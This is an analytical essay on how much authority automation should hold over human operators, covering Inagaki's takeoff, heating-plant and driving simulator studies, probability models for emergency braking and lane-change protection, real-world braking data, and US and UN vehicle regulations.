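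Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that messages advising the pilot what to do, such as "Abort", worked better than an engine failure caution. But "Abort" may be right when it appears and wrong by the time the pilot has read it and reached for the throttles. The team suggested showing the pilot how long the advice would remain valid, and warned that such short-lived advice could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence.

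The same researchers compared the two remedies in a flight simulator of a twin-engine aircraft. They varied the display, the time of the failure and who had authority. In the manual mode, the human made every decision. In the adaptive mode, the computer could take over and continue the takeoff when it calculated that a human could no longer begin aborting it before V1. Some overruns happened in the manual mode even with the better display, but none happened in the adaptive mode.

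This result supports the model, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because the computer took over to prevent late stops, which cause overruns. It is harder to know how often a computer would force a takeoff that the pilot had good reason to reject. V1 is also calculated from figures such as the aircraft's weight, and a mistake in those figures would give both the pilot and the computer the wrong V1.

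### A heating plant with leaking pipes

Neville Moray, Inagaki and Makoto Itoh studied the same arrangement outside aviation and published a paper on time-critical fault management in 2000. Inagaki had described an experiment from this work in Scerbo and Mouloua. In it, thirty computer science students ran a simulated central heating system for a block of flats. They controlled the temperature by hand and dealt with pipes that leaked or broke. They were supposed to send a repair crew for a leak and shut the plant down for a break.

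A computer reported to the students which of the two faults had occurred, and its messages were correct 100, 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Every student worked in a manual mode, in which the computer only gave advice, and an adaptive mode, in which it could send the crew or shut down the plant on its own. Half started in the manual mode and half in the adaptive mode.

Far more accidents happened in the manual mode. Accidents included a pump running dry, water flooding the floor, and the flats becoming too hot or too cold. Inagaki reports F(1, 2) = 438.86, p = 0.0023. The 2 reflects how much independent data the test used, and it is oddly low, since 30 people in six groups would normally give 24. This makes the statistical strength of the result hard to judge, although its direction is clear.

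The adaptive mode was better only in some respects. Less reliable messages led to more needless shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that humans should stay in control if the aim is to avoid these. For small faults, the students limited the loss of water more efficiently, especially with reliable messages. For severe faults, the adaptive mode limited it better, even with unreliable messages. This fits the takeoff model fairly well, because the machine helped most when delay would do serious harm.

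The experiment also led the team to propose level 6.5, which Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh later tried in their simulation of braking cars.

### Trust in a machine that can take over

People may reject a machine that improves safety if they don't trust it. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied how people rated their trust in adaptive automation. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, but also when the automation was right and the person disagreed with it.

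That is a serious problem for the takeoff computer, which would take over exactly when a pilot might want to do something else. A pilot who believed that stopping was right could trust the computer less afterward, even if it had just prevented an overrun.

Itoh and his colleagues also studied safety actions that the person could not block. Trust held steady if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes. No real warning system is completely reliable, so designers should expect trust to fall.

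Trust affects what people do as well as how they feel. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes experiments in which operators could choose whether to use three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on their trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. A pilot, however, could not decline a machine-initiated shift of control in the last second before V1.

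### A simulated reactor accident

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found that the best level of automation can depend on what designers want to improve. Inagaki summarises their computer simulation of a burst steam generator tube in a pressurised water reactor. The simulation covers one part of one step in the seven-step emergency procedure. In that part, the operator and the automation close a valve to stop coolant flowing through a pipe, then check that the valve has closed.

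One study compared automation at level 5, which needs the operator's approval, with levels 6 and 7, which do not. It varied how reliable the operator and the automation were. Level 6 had the shortest expected time to finish the job, and level 7 gave the operator the lightest mental load.

Level 6 was faster than level 7, even though level 7 has no veto period. This may be because an operator who stops a wrong action early saves the time needed to correct it. Neither level was best on both measures, so a designer would have to decide whether the plant could better tolerate a few lost seconds or a busier operator. The workload figures came from a theory of how tasks compete for a person's attention, so they would need testing with real operators.

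### Evidence for letting the human choose

Some laboratory studies from the early 1990s favoured letting people choose when to automate a task, but Harris and colleagues found that this could work less well when the workload changed abruptly. An engine failure during takeoff is an extreme case of such a change, so the studies that favour human choice are weak evidence against a computer that takes over only near V1, though better evidence against one that keeps adjusting the workload throughout a flight.

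An experiment by Eischeid, Scerbo and Freeman shows how such constant adjustment can go wrong. They measured the brain activity of 24 students during a tracking task. A computer estimated each student's engagement from the readings, then left the whole task to the student, shared it or took it over. Students did worse on their half of a shared task than on the same half when they controlled everything. In the shared mode, their average error was 8.6 with an expert computer and 14.7 with a novice one. The computer switched modes so often that the researchers did not consider the experiment a fair test of sharing.

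Frequent changes are not always harmful, however. Glenn and colleagues found no harm from automation that switched on and off during a flight management task, and people reacted faster in one part of the task.

### What the model leaves out

Inagaki also has a more general mathematical argument against always giving the human final authority. Let f(x) be the performance of the whole system at level of automation x. If the human must always have final authority, the designer can use only levels 1 to 5. Allowing higher levels adds options, and the best result from a larger set cannot be worse than the best result from a smaller set within it:

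max f(x) over levels 1 to 10 ≥ max f(x) over levels 1 to 5

The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible choices. A system with more options will perform better only if it picks the right one at the right time. The possibility of a change may itself lower performance, for example by making the pilot unsure who is in control. A simple rule that everyone understands could work better in practice than a flexible one that is better in theory.

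The simplified formula treats the pilot's chances of misreading a warning as fixed, but experience can change them. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. If pilots react the same way, a poor sensor both causes false warnings and makes pilots slower to act on correct ones.

The distrustful policy doesn't suit other cockpit warnings either. A pilot on final approach who pulls up after a false warning that the ground is too close has to make an unnecessary second approach, but one who ignores a correct warning may crash. Pilots should therefore pull up without stopping to analyse the warning, and Inagaki observes that this conflicts with the habit of careful thought the rest of their job requires.

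A warning about another aircraft is harder to judge, because an unnecessary climb can create a new collision risk. Inagaki and Parasuraman found in 2000 that the best policy in this case depends on the system's reliability, the chance of meeting other aircraft and the harm a wrong or late response could cause. A pilot in doubt therefore cannot respond to all these warnings in the same way.

Inagaki warned that mathematical models may not capture people's emotions, such as the mix of distrust and overconfidence that operators can feel towards the same machine. His takeoff model also covers only one decision, so it does not specify how the pilot should regain full control once the aircraft is in the air.

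Some researchers object to dividing the work this way. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's criticism of automation that "grabs the controls" while humans passively oversee it. She wants people and machines to work as teams, with shared responsibility and machine behaviour that people can explain. Any explanation would have to come before the flight, because there is no time for one in the last second before V1. Inagaki included a similar condition in his proposal: the machine may act without an order only if the operators clearly understand beforehand when it will do so and what it will do.

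## Emergency braking and blocked lane changes

Inagaki and his colleagues tested their takeoff computer in a simulator, but automatic emergency braking, which uses the same idea, is now common in cars. IIHS, a US road safety institute, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

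*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a system that tightens the seat belts and sounds a warning as the car closes in on a vehicle ahead, then applies the brakes if the driver is late in braking.

Inagaki also distinguishes two kinds of authority that a machine might have. It could act when a person is unable to, as an emergency brake does, or stop a person from doing what they want, as a car does if it refuses to change lanes. He saw no serious concerns about the first and expected controversy about the second. His view of the first seems too relaxed, since a car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway can cause a crash. The model he later published with Sheridan covers both kinds and allows for computer errors.

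### A driver who fails to brake

Inagaki and Sheridan compare a computer that only warns a distracted driver with one that brakes. Each computer checks the traffic first and then the brake pedal, and it acts only if it detects danger and the driver isn't braking.

The computer may be wrong about either, so the model needs separate symbols for the truth and for the computer's judgement. Quotation marks indicate the judgement.

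| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U or S | The traffic really is unsafe, or really is safe |
| "U" or "S" | The computer judges it unsafe, or safe |
| A or NA | The driver really is acting (here, braking), or is taking no action |
| "A" or "NA" | The computer judges that the driver is acting, or is not |
| IA | The driver initiates the action after a warning |

P(x|y) is the probability of x when y is true. For example, P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises a real danger. When the traffic is unsafe and the driver isn't braking, the chances of preventing a crash are:

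With a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

With automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning and automatic braking both require the computer to detect the danger and the driver's failure to act on it. Only the warning also requires the driver to respond.

Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of real dangers and 98 per cent of drivers who aren't braking, and that 80 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.98 = 93 per cent of the crashes, and a warning prevents 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 74 per cent. Other numbers would change the size of the gap, but the warning would never prevent more crashes than automatic braking, because it also depends on the driver responding in time.

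The formulas make automatic braking look a little better than it is. They assume that braking, once triggered, always prevents the crash, which is false on ice or if the car ahead stops too abruptly. They also assume that the computer's errors in reading the traffic are independent of its errors in reading the brake pedal, which is reasonable here because the two kinds of fault have little to do with each other.

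The computer can also step in unnecessarily. If the traffic is unsafe but the driver is already braking, the probability of this is P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). A needless warning may annoy or confuse the driver. With needless automatic braking, the driver may notice the car slowing a bit harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this mistake to be rare because modern cars already detect when the driver presses the brake pedal.

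The more serious mistake happens when the traffic is safe and the driver, quite properly, isn't braking. The chance that the computer steps in anyway is:

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

False alarms are equally likely for warnings and automatic braking, but a false warning makes drivers trust the system less, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit them.

### How false braking can outnumber real braking

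Because emergencies are rare, even a small P("U"|S) can make most of the computer's interventions false. Suppose the computer judges the traffic at a million moments when the driver isn't braking, and 100 of them are real emergencies. With the figures above, it brakes in 93 of the 100. If it mistakes safe traffic for unsafe only once in 1,000 times, it also brakes in about 980 of the 999,900 safe moments, so more than nine in ten of its interventions are false.

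Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a false braking does. In the same 100 emergencies, automatic braking prevents about 19 more crashes than a warning would. Dividing these 19 crashes by the number of false brakings gives the most harm that each false braking could do, on average, before the warning became the better choice. (This ignores the harm done by false warnings.)

| Chance of mistaking safe traffic for unsafe | Real emergencies braked for | False brakings | Most harm a false braking may do |
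|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 980 | 1/50 of a crash |
| 1 in 100,000 | 93 | 10 | 2 crashes |
| 1 in 1 million | 93 | 1 | 19 crashes |

In the first row, automatic braking is better only if fewer than about one false braking in 50 causes a crash as bad as the ones it prevents. In the second row, it would be better even if every false braking caused such a crash. So a designer cannot call an error rate low without knowing how rare emergencies are. If real emergencies were ten times rarer than in this example, the error rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the same ratio of false brakings to prevented crashes.

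Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could make fewer false judgements by waiting as long as possible to collect more information. Waiting suits automatic braking better than a warning, because the driver needs time to react to a warning. A car can therefore use both, with an early warning that is sometimes wrong and late braking that is wrong much less often. The drawback of the early warning is that false alarms lower P(IA|warning).

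Preparing the brakes early also saves time. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, describe a driver who wants to overtake and keeps looking in the mirror for a gap. The computer infers that the driver may not be watching the car ahead and arms the emergency brake. If the car ahead then slows sharply, the computer warns and brakes at once (level 6.5). If nothing happens, it disarms the brake, and the driver never learns it was armed. Inagaki and Itoh put the silent arming at level 8. They defend this high level by arguing that the arming cannot surprise anyone and that telling drivers everything would annoy them.

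The computer could also use sensors in the seat. Inagaki's 2008 paper describes sensors that pick up pressure patterns, from which software can tell whether a driver is ready to brake or has both feet on the floor. He notes that a car that could predict a late reaction could brake a bit earlier, with a better result. But it would then be braking on a prediction about the driver as well as a judgement about the traffic, and a driver with both feet on the floor may still be watching the road attentively.

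### A driver who steers into an occupied lane

In the second half of the model, the driver's error is taking an unsafe action rather than failing to act. The driver wants to overtake, sees a fast car pass in the next lane, and starts to move out behind it without noticing another fast car approaching.

The computer now has to work in the opposite order, first judging whether the driver is about to change lanes and then whether the next lane is safe. The first judgement is harder than reading a brake pedal because the computer must make it before the driver has done very much. Inagaki describes a model by Zhou and colleagues that counts how often a truck driver has looked in the side mirror in the last ten seconds. It can detect the intention to change lanes a couple of seconds before the truck starts to move across.

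If the computer decides that the driver is about to make an unsafe lane change, designers can choose between three responses. It can sound a warning. It can apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets the driver overpower it. Or it can apply hard protection, which blocks or ignores the driver's steering for a while. With BO for a driver who breaks off the lane change, the chances of preventing a crash are:

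With a warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

With soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

With hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Suppose the computer recognises 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of unsafe gaps, and that 70 per cent of drivers abandon the lane change after a warning and 80 per cent when the wheel stiffens. The warning then prevents 60 per cent of the crashes, soft protection 68 per cent and hard protection 86 per cent. Hard protection always does at least as well as the other two, for the same reason as automatic braking did. Which of the other two prevents more crashes depends on how drivers react, and the model gives no reason to expect that more drivers will respond to a stiff wheel than to a sound.

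The computer's mistakes matter more here than in the braking case. If the lane change is safe, the chance that the computer objects to it is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), whichever response the designers have chosen. A driver can ignore a false warning or override false soft protection, but false hard protection makes a safe lane change impossible. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can make P("U"|S) very small. Engineers tend to accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a danger, and drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe. If the computer misjudged one safe gap in 100, and drivers attempted 1,000 safe lane changes for every unsafe one, it would object to nine safe changes for every unsafe attempt.

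If the computer wrongly infers that a driver intends to change lanes, a warning will annoy the driver for no reason, while silent protection will probably go unnoticed because the driver can feel the stiff wheel only by turning it. This favours silent protection, but a driver who does turn the wheel will meet resistance without an explanation. Adding an alert changes silent protection from level 7 to level 6.5 and brings back the needless warnings.

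Inagaki gives an example of how hard protection can kill. You are driving behind a tanker full of petrol when it brakes so suddenly that you cannot stop in time. You steer for the next lane with no time to check for traffic. The computer has detected a car approaching there, so it cancels your steering, and your car carries on towards the tanker. Startled, you turn the wheel harder, and hit the tanker. With soft protection, you could have forced your way into the next lane, risking one collision to avoid a worse one.

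The computer in this example may have been right about the next lane but wrong to treat the lane change as an error. Inagaki thinks a machine cannot reliably tell whether a driver has overlooked the approaching car, has judged it far enough away, or has seen it and has a good reason to move anyway. He therefore considers soft protection safer for lane changes, though he accepts that it will sometimes let a mistaken driver crash.

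Inagaki defends hard protection in a different setting, where a driver in a car park means to brake but presses the accelerator. If the computer recognises the car park and detects a strong push on the accelerator, it blocks the acceleration and brakes, and the driver cannot overrule it. Inagaki argues that the computer is carrying out the driver's intention to brake and overriding only a slip of the foot. That seems right in nearly every case. It still rests on a guess about what the driver wants, but almost nobody has a good reason to accelerate hard in a car park, and the car is usually moving slowly when the computer intervenes.

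### What drivers did in simulators, and what they accepted

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested both situations on ten students in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h on a motorway while answering a simple sum aloud every three seconds, a task meant to make them less aware of the traffic. In the lane-changing test, a lane closure forced them to change lanes while a faster car was in their blind spot. In the braking test, a fast car cut in front of them and then slowed sharply.

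Each student met each situation twice under each kind of support, which gives 20 encounters per cell:

| Support | Crashes when changing lanes | Crashes when the car ahead slowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 |
| Warning | 1 | 2 |
| Automatic action | 3 | 0 |

The automatic action was hard protection in the lane-changing test and emergency braking in the other test. Automatic braking did best, as the model predicts. Hard protection did no better than the warning, which the model does not predict. However, a difference of two crashes may well be due to chance. All ten students drove without support first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in both tests.

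The students also rated each kind of support. For braking, they accepted the automatic action as readily as the warning. For lane changes, they considered the two about equally effective but found hard protection significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan, looking back at experiments from 2007 and 2008, saw the same pattern and conjectured that people accept a machine that does what they were unable or failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

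The experiments could also mean that drivers disliked the lack of an explanation more than the prohibition itself. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared the same three kinds of support in *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007) and concluded that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. In the preliminary experiments that Inagaki and Itoh mention in their paper on driver monitoring, people did not always appreciate an intervention whose purpose they failed to understand, even though it had greatly reduced their accidents. Drivers can see why their car brakes behind a slowing vehicle, but they cannot see why turning the wheel has no effect when the other car is hidden in the blind spot.

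A later experiment counts against the simple version of the conjecture. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning, soft protection and hard protection for drivers changing lanes toward a car in their blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. So people don't always object when their car blocks a lane change, and the details of the design seem to matter a lot.

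Drivers may overpower soft protection by mistake. In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) found both warnings and soft protection effective. However, warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could fail when drivers who were unsure of the situation reasoned wrongly about it. For example, a driver who feels the wheel stiffen may think the steering is faulty and push harder.

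Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* describes three simulator experiments, with 130 drivers in all, and compares soft and hard protection. Soft protection raised the resistance of the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. Hard protection disconnected the wheel from the tyres and steered the car itself, leaving the driver in control of speed only. The driver heard a sound when the system took over the steering, and again when it returned control after the hazard had left the system's range.

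In the first experiment, the system could not detect some hazards, such as a fast car coming from well behind or a car ahead that stopped suddenly just after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change. With these hazards, drivers had 39 collisions in 96 trials with soft protection and 43 in 96 with hard protection, so hard protection no longer had an advantage.

In the second experiment, Muslim and Itoh widened the system's range so it could detect every hazard. They also added an adaptive design that stiffened the wheel by different amounts depending on where the other car was, and took over the steering only if that car was in the blind spot.

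| Support in the second experiment | Collisions in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft protection | 10 |
| Adaptive design | 5 |
| Hard protection | 0 |

Drivers trusted the adaptive design significantly more than hard protection, although it prevented fewer collisions. Each group had only ten drivers. The simulator also favoured hard protection because its screens did not show the blind spot, so the computer could detect a car that the driver could not see. On a real road, a driver can turn to look and may have information that the computer lacks.

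Drivers also turned the wheel further under hard protection than under soft protection. Muslim and Itoh take this as a sign that drivers understood hard protection less well. It fits Inagaki's tanker example, in which a driver whose steering has no effect steers harder. The extra steering also makes it harder to return control safely, because the car could veer across the road if the wheel is still turned when the system reconnects it.

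In the third experiment, 42 people drove through the same four hazards once a week. In the first week, without support, they had 77 collisions in 168 trials. In the second week, with the adaptive design and a manual, they had 26. After practical training of a kind few car owners get, they had 8 in the third week and none in the fourth. Muslim and Itoh credit the training, but by the fourth week the drivers had also met the same hazards three times.

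### Crashes on real roads

Emergency braking has been in ordinary cars long enough to show up in accident records. The largest study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool data for the research organisation MITRE to analyse. It combined police crash reports with manufacturers' records of which systems each vehicle had. According to Automotive Dive, the study covered 98 million vehicles of 168 models and about 21 million crashes in 16 states, and analysed 2.1 million of those crashes.

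Vehicles with emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes. The reduction rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023, according to Business Wire's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. Systems that also detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent.

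People chose to buy the vehicles in these comparisons, so other differences between the cars or their drivers may account for some of the gap. But such differences are unlikely to explain most of an effect of about a half across nine model years and that many crashes. The effect is also smaller than the 93 per cent in the worked example, because the example counted only crashes in which the driver did nothing and assumed that braking always prevented them. A car that brakes late and hits the vehicle ahead at 10 km/h instead of 50 is still recorded as a crash, although the braking may have saved someone's life.

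Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that Japanese authorities feared drivers would stop paying attention if the car took every safety action for them. Japan's emergency braking systems at the time were therefore designed to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it.

Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on an emergency brake in this way. They hardly ever see it work, so they have little chance to build trust in it. They would gain nothing by relying on it, because it acts for only a few seconds, and they would risk their lives, because they would have no time to correct it if it failed. Adaptive cruise control is different, because it works for hours and lets the driver relax.

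The argument overlooks that a driver can gain something by relying on the brake, such as looking at a phone for longer in the belief that the car will brake if anything happens. In the 2005 simulation by Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, drivers who relaxed like this could lose much of the benefit of a higher level of automation. But the PARTS data come from real drivers, including any who had become careless because of the system, and crashes still fell by about half. Carelessness may have reduced the benefit of emergency braking without eliminating it.

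False braking is harder to find in such data. If a car brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it, police may record an ordinary rear-end crash and blame the driver behind, so investigators depend heavily on complaints. In February 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into sudden braking in about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints, many from drivers who were using cruise control. That month they also began investigating the emergency brakes of about 1.7 million Honda cars, and in 2024 they widened the Honda investigation to nearly three million. Some of the Honda drivers reported crashes and injuries.

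Complaints can't be used to calculate the rate of false braking, because many drivers never report it and some may report braking that was justified by something they had not seen. It is also hard to blame one system for the braking in the Tesla complaints, because drivers usually cannot tell whether the emergency brake or the cruise control slowed the car.

### The US standard and the UN regulation

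In 2024, the US government issued a safety standard, FMVSS 127, that requires most new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The brakes must respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and to a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. The car must also avoid hitting either in a series of tests at increasing speeds.

The deadline for large manufacturers is September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA proposed to move it to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA announced the proposal in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published.

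NHTSA's technical reason for the delay is that, in its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected braking. A car needs about four times as far to stop from 90 mph as from 45 mph, so the computer has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is much farther away, and it cannot follow Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion to wait for more information. So a rule that demands earlier braking will tend to produce more false braking unless the sensors improve.

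Critics consider the extra time unnecessary, and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected on the day of the announcement. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group's complaint that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. Nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay mostly affects how well it must work at high speed, in the dark and for pedestrians. Pedestrians may have the most to lose because existing systems have done so little for them.

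The US standard and UN Regulation 152 both distinguish the driver's right to override emergency braking while it is happening from the right to switch the whole system off beforehand. Regulation 152 covers cars and vans in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one braking | Does not spell out a right to override | The driver must be able to interrupt it by a positive action |
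| Switching the system off | No control whose only purpose is to switch it off, except in police vehicles | Allowed, with at least two deliberate actions and only at 10 km/h or less |
| Switching back on | | Automatic at the next start |

The UN regulation's examples of a positive action are pressing the accelerator right down and using the indicator. The action must show that the driver is aware of the emergency, so a light touch on a control is not enough. This test is stricter than the one in HAVEit's emergency mode, where a hand on the wheel could count as a takeover. It also fits a principle of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which Inagaki (2011) describes, that a driver should be able to override an assistance system while it is acting.

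Limits on switching off emergency braking make sense because any one driver rarely faces a real emergency. A driver who has had three false brakings and no real one may reasonably conclude that the system is useless, even if it would one day save their life. An unrestricted off switch would let that driver disable it permanently. The UN regulation allows a switch but requires the system to turn back on for the next journey. The US standard is stricter, though it lets a manufacturer disable the braking as a side effect of another setting, such as one for towing a trailer.

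However, a driver who can override emergency braking may do so by mistake. In Inagaki's car park example, a driver who means to brake stamps on the accelerator. If that happens on the road with a stopped car ahead, the emergency braking system may treat the hard push as a deliberate override and release the brakes, because it can measure how far the pedal is pressed but can only infer whether the driver meant to press it.

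## The driver who does not answer a takeover request

Automatic emergency braking acts for a few seconds while a person is driving. An automated lane keeping system does all the steering, braking and accelerating for long stretches of motorway, and the driver may look away from the road. Eventually the car reaches an exit, roadworks or heavy rain and has to return control to the driver, who by then may be absorbed in something else, asleep or ill.

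*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the car must do when the driver does not answer a takeover request. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h, and the limit was raised to 130 km/h in January 2023. A car may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

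The car industry calls such a system "level 3". The număr comes from a scale published by the engineering body SAE, which is separate from Sheridan's ten levels. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must answer a takeover request.

### From the request to the stop

While it drives, the car has to keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It monitors signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

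The request then runs to a timetable.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and, if moving, add one the driver can feel |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
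| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights and slow down, aiming for no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on and stay put until someone drives the car away |

The limits come from the version that took effect in 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a log of the amendments, summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to these limits.

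A driver who falls asleep can therefore be asleep for 55 seconds before the car starts to stop. The checks may take 30 seconds to lapse, the warning may last 15 and the request lasts at least 10. At 130 km/h, the car covers 2 kilometres in that time. The car keeps driving itself throughout, which reduces the danger, and it needs a driver only if something comes up that it cannot handle.

If the car knows in advance where it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not answer. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request has to start at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres. A car that brakes more gently or has to change lanes needs more.

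For an event that the car could not foresee, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. That may leave the driver much less than 10 seconds. The car can't rely on the driver to deal with a sudden obstacle, so the regulation also requires it to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. If the car or its automation has failed severely, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

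A car under Regulation 157 differs from the HAVEit car, which raised the level of automation when the driver did not respond. The Regulation 157 car is already doing all the driving when it requests a takeover. If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the only new authority the car gains is to end the journey.

### The emergency manoeuvre

Under the regulation, a collision is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent it. The car must then act without first issuing a takeover request. It may brake as hard as it can, steer around the obstacle, or both.

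A car travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If a stationary obstacle appears closer than that, the car is in an emergency and would reach the obstacle in less than four seconds at full speed. Asking the driver to take over and then waiting 10 seconds would be useless. The car only has to show the driver a visual signal, and it carries on driving once the danger has passed, so the driver may never need to do anything.

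Steering around an obstacle can put the car in the path of other traffic. The car may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough, if crossing is at least as safe as braking, and if no vehicle in the other lane would have to brake harder than it can manage.

A driver who looks up during an emergency manoeuvre may be unable to take over, because the regulation lets manufacturers delay switching the automation off for the few seconds until the risk of collision has gone. HAVEit let the driver lower the level of automation even in an emergency. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation normally lets the driver take over at any point, although Herzberger and colleagues would have banned this. The regulation seems right in both cases, because a minimal risk manoeuvre is slow enough for a driver to wake up, look around and make a sensible decision,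 while an emergency manoeuvre may be over before the driver has understood why it started.

### Which actions count as taking over

A hand on the wheel could be enough to take control of the HAVEit car. Regulation 157 asks for more.

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Presses the off control deliberately while in charge of the steering | The system switches off |
| Holds the wheel and steers with enough force for long enough | The system switches off |
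| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the car, or overrides it with the accelerator | The system switches off |
| Takes hold of the wheel in answer to a request or during the stop, and is attentive | The system switches off |
| Brakes or accelerates firmly without holding the wheel | The car issues a takeover request |
| Uses the indicator | The car issues a takeover request |

The off control needs a safeguard against accidental use, such as requiring a double press. The force needed to override the steering also has to vary with how attentive the driver is. A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or that their head movements are mainly directed at the driving.

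Regulation 157 links the handover to a request that must be hard to miss, and it requires the car to tell the driver when the system switches off. These rules would have helped Inagaki on the expressway near Tokyo, but HAVEit's interlocked transitions might not have.

The car also must not switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance when the driver takes over, because the driver might assume the car was still steering. However, it may fade out its steering support gradually to get the driver used to the task, and emergency braking must stay on.

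The regulation's strongest limit on the driver's control concerns dangerous inputs. If the car detects an imminent risk of collision caused by the driver's use of the controls, it may reduce or suppress that input. For example, if a driver wakes with a start and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may weaken the swerve or block it. The regulation requires neither, so two cars with the same approval could react differently.

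The clause is hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, under which the driver can override the system "at any time". It also raises the problem of Inagaki's petrol tanker, because the test is whether the driver's input would cause a collision, not whether it would prevent a worse one. The situation should at least arise less often here, because the car was setting the following distance and must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. But if the car's estimate of the gap to the tanker was wrong, its assessment of the next lane could be wrong too.

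### What the Vienna Convention requires

The Vienna Convention has become less strict since the HAVEit researchers kept the driver's right to override for legal reasons.

Under an amendment to Article 8 that took effect in March 2016, a system that influences the driving complies if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The override condition applies only to systems that do not meet those regulations, though people often describe it as a condition for every system. A car that meets Regulation 157 complies by the first route, so the clause on suppressing the driver's input does not breach the convention.

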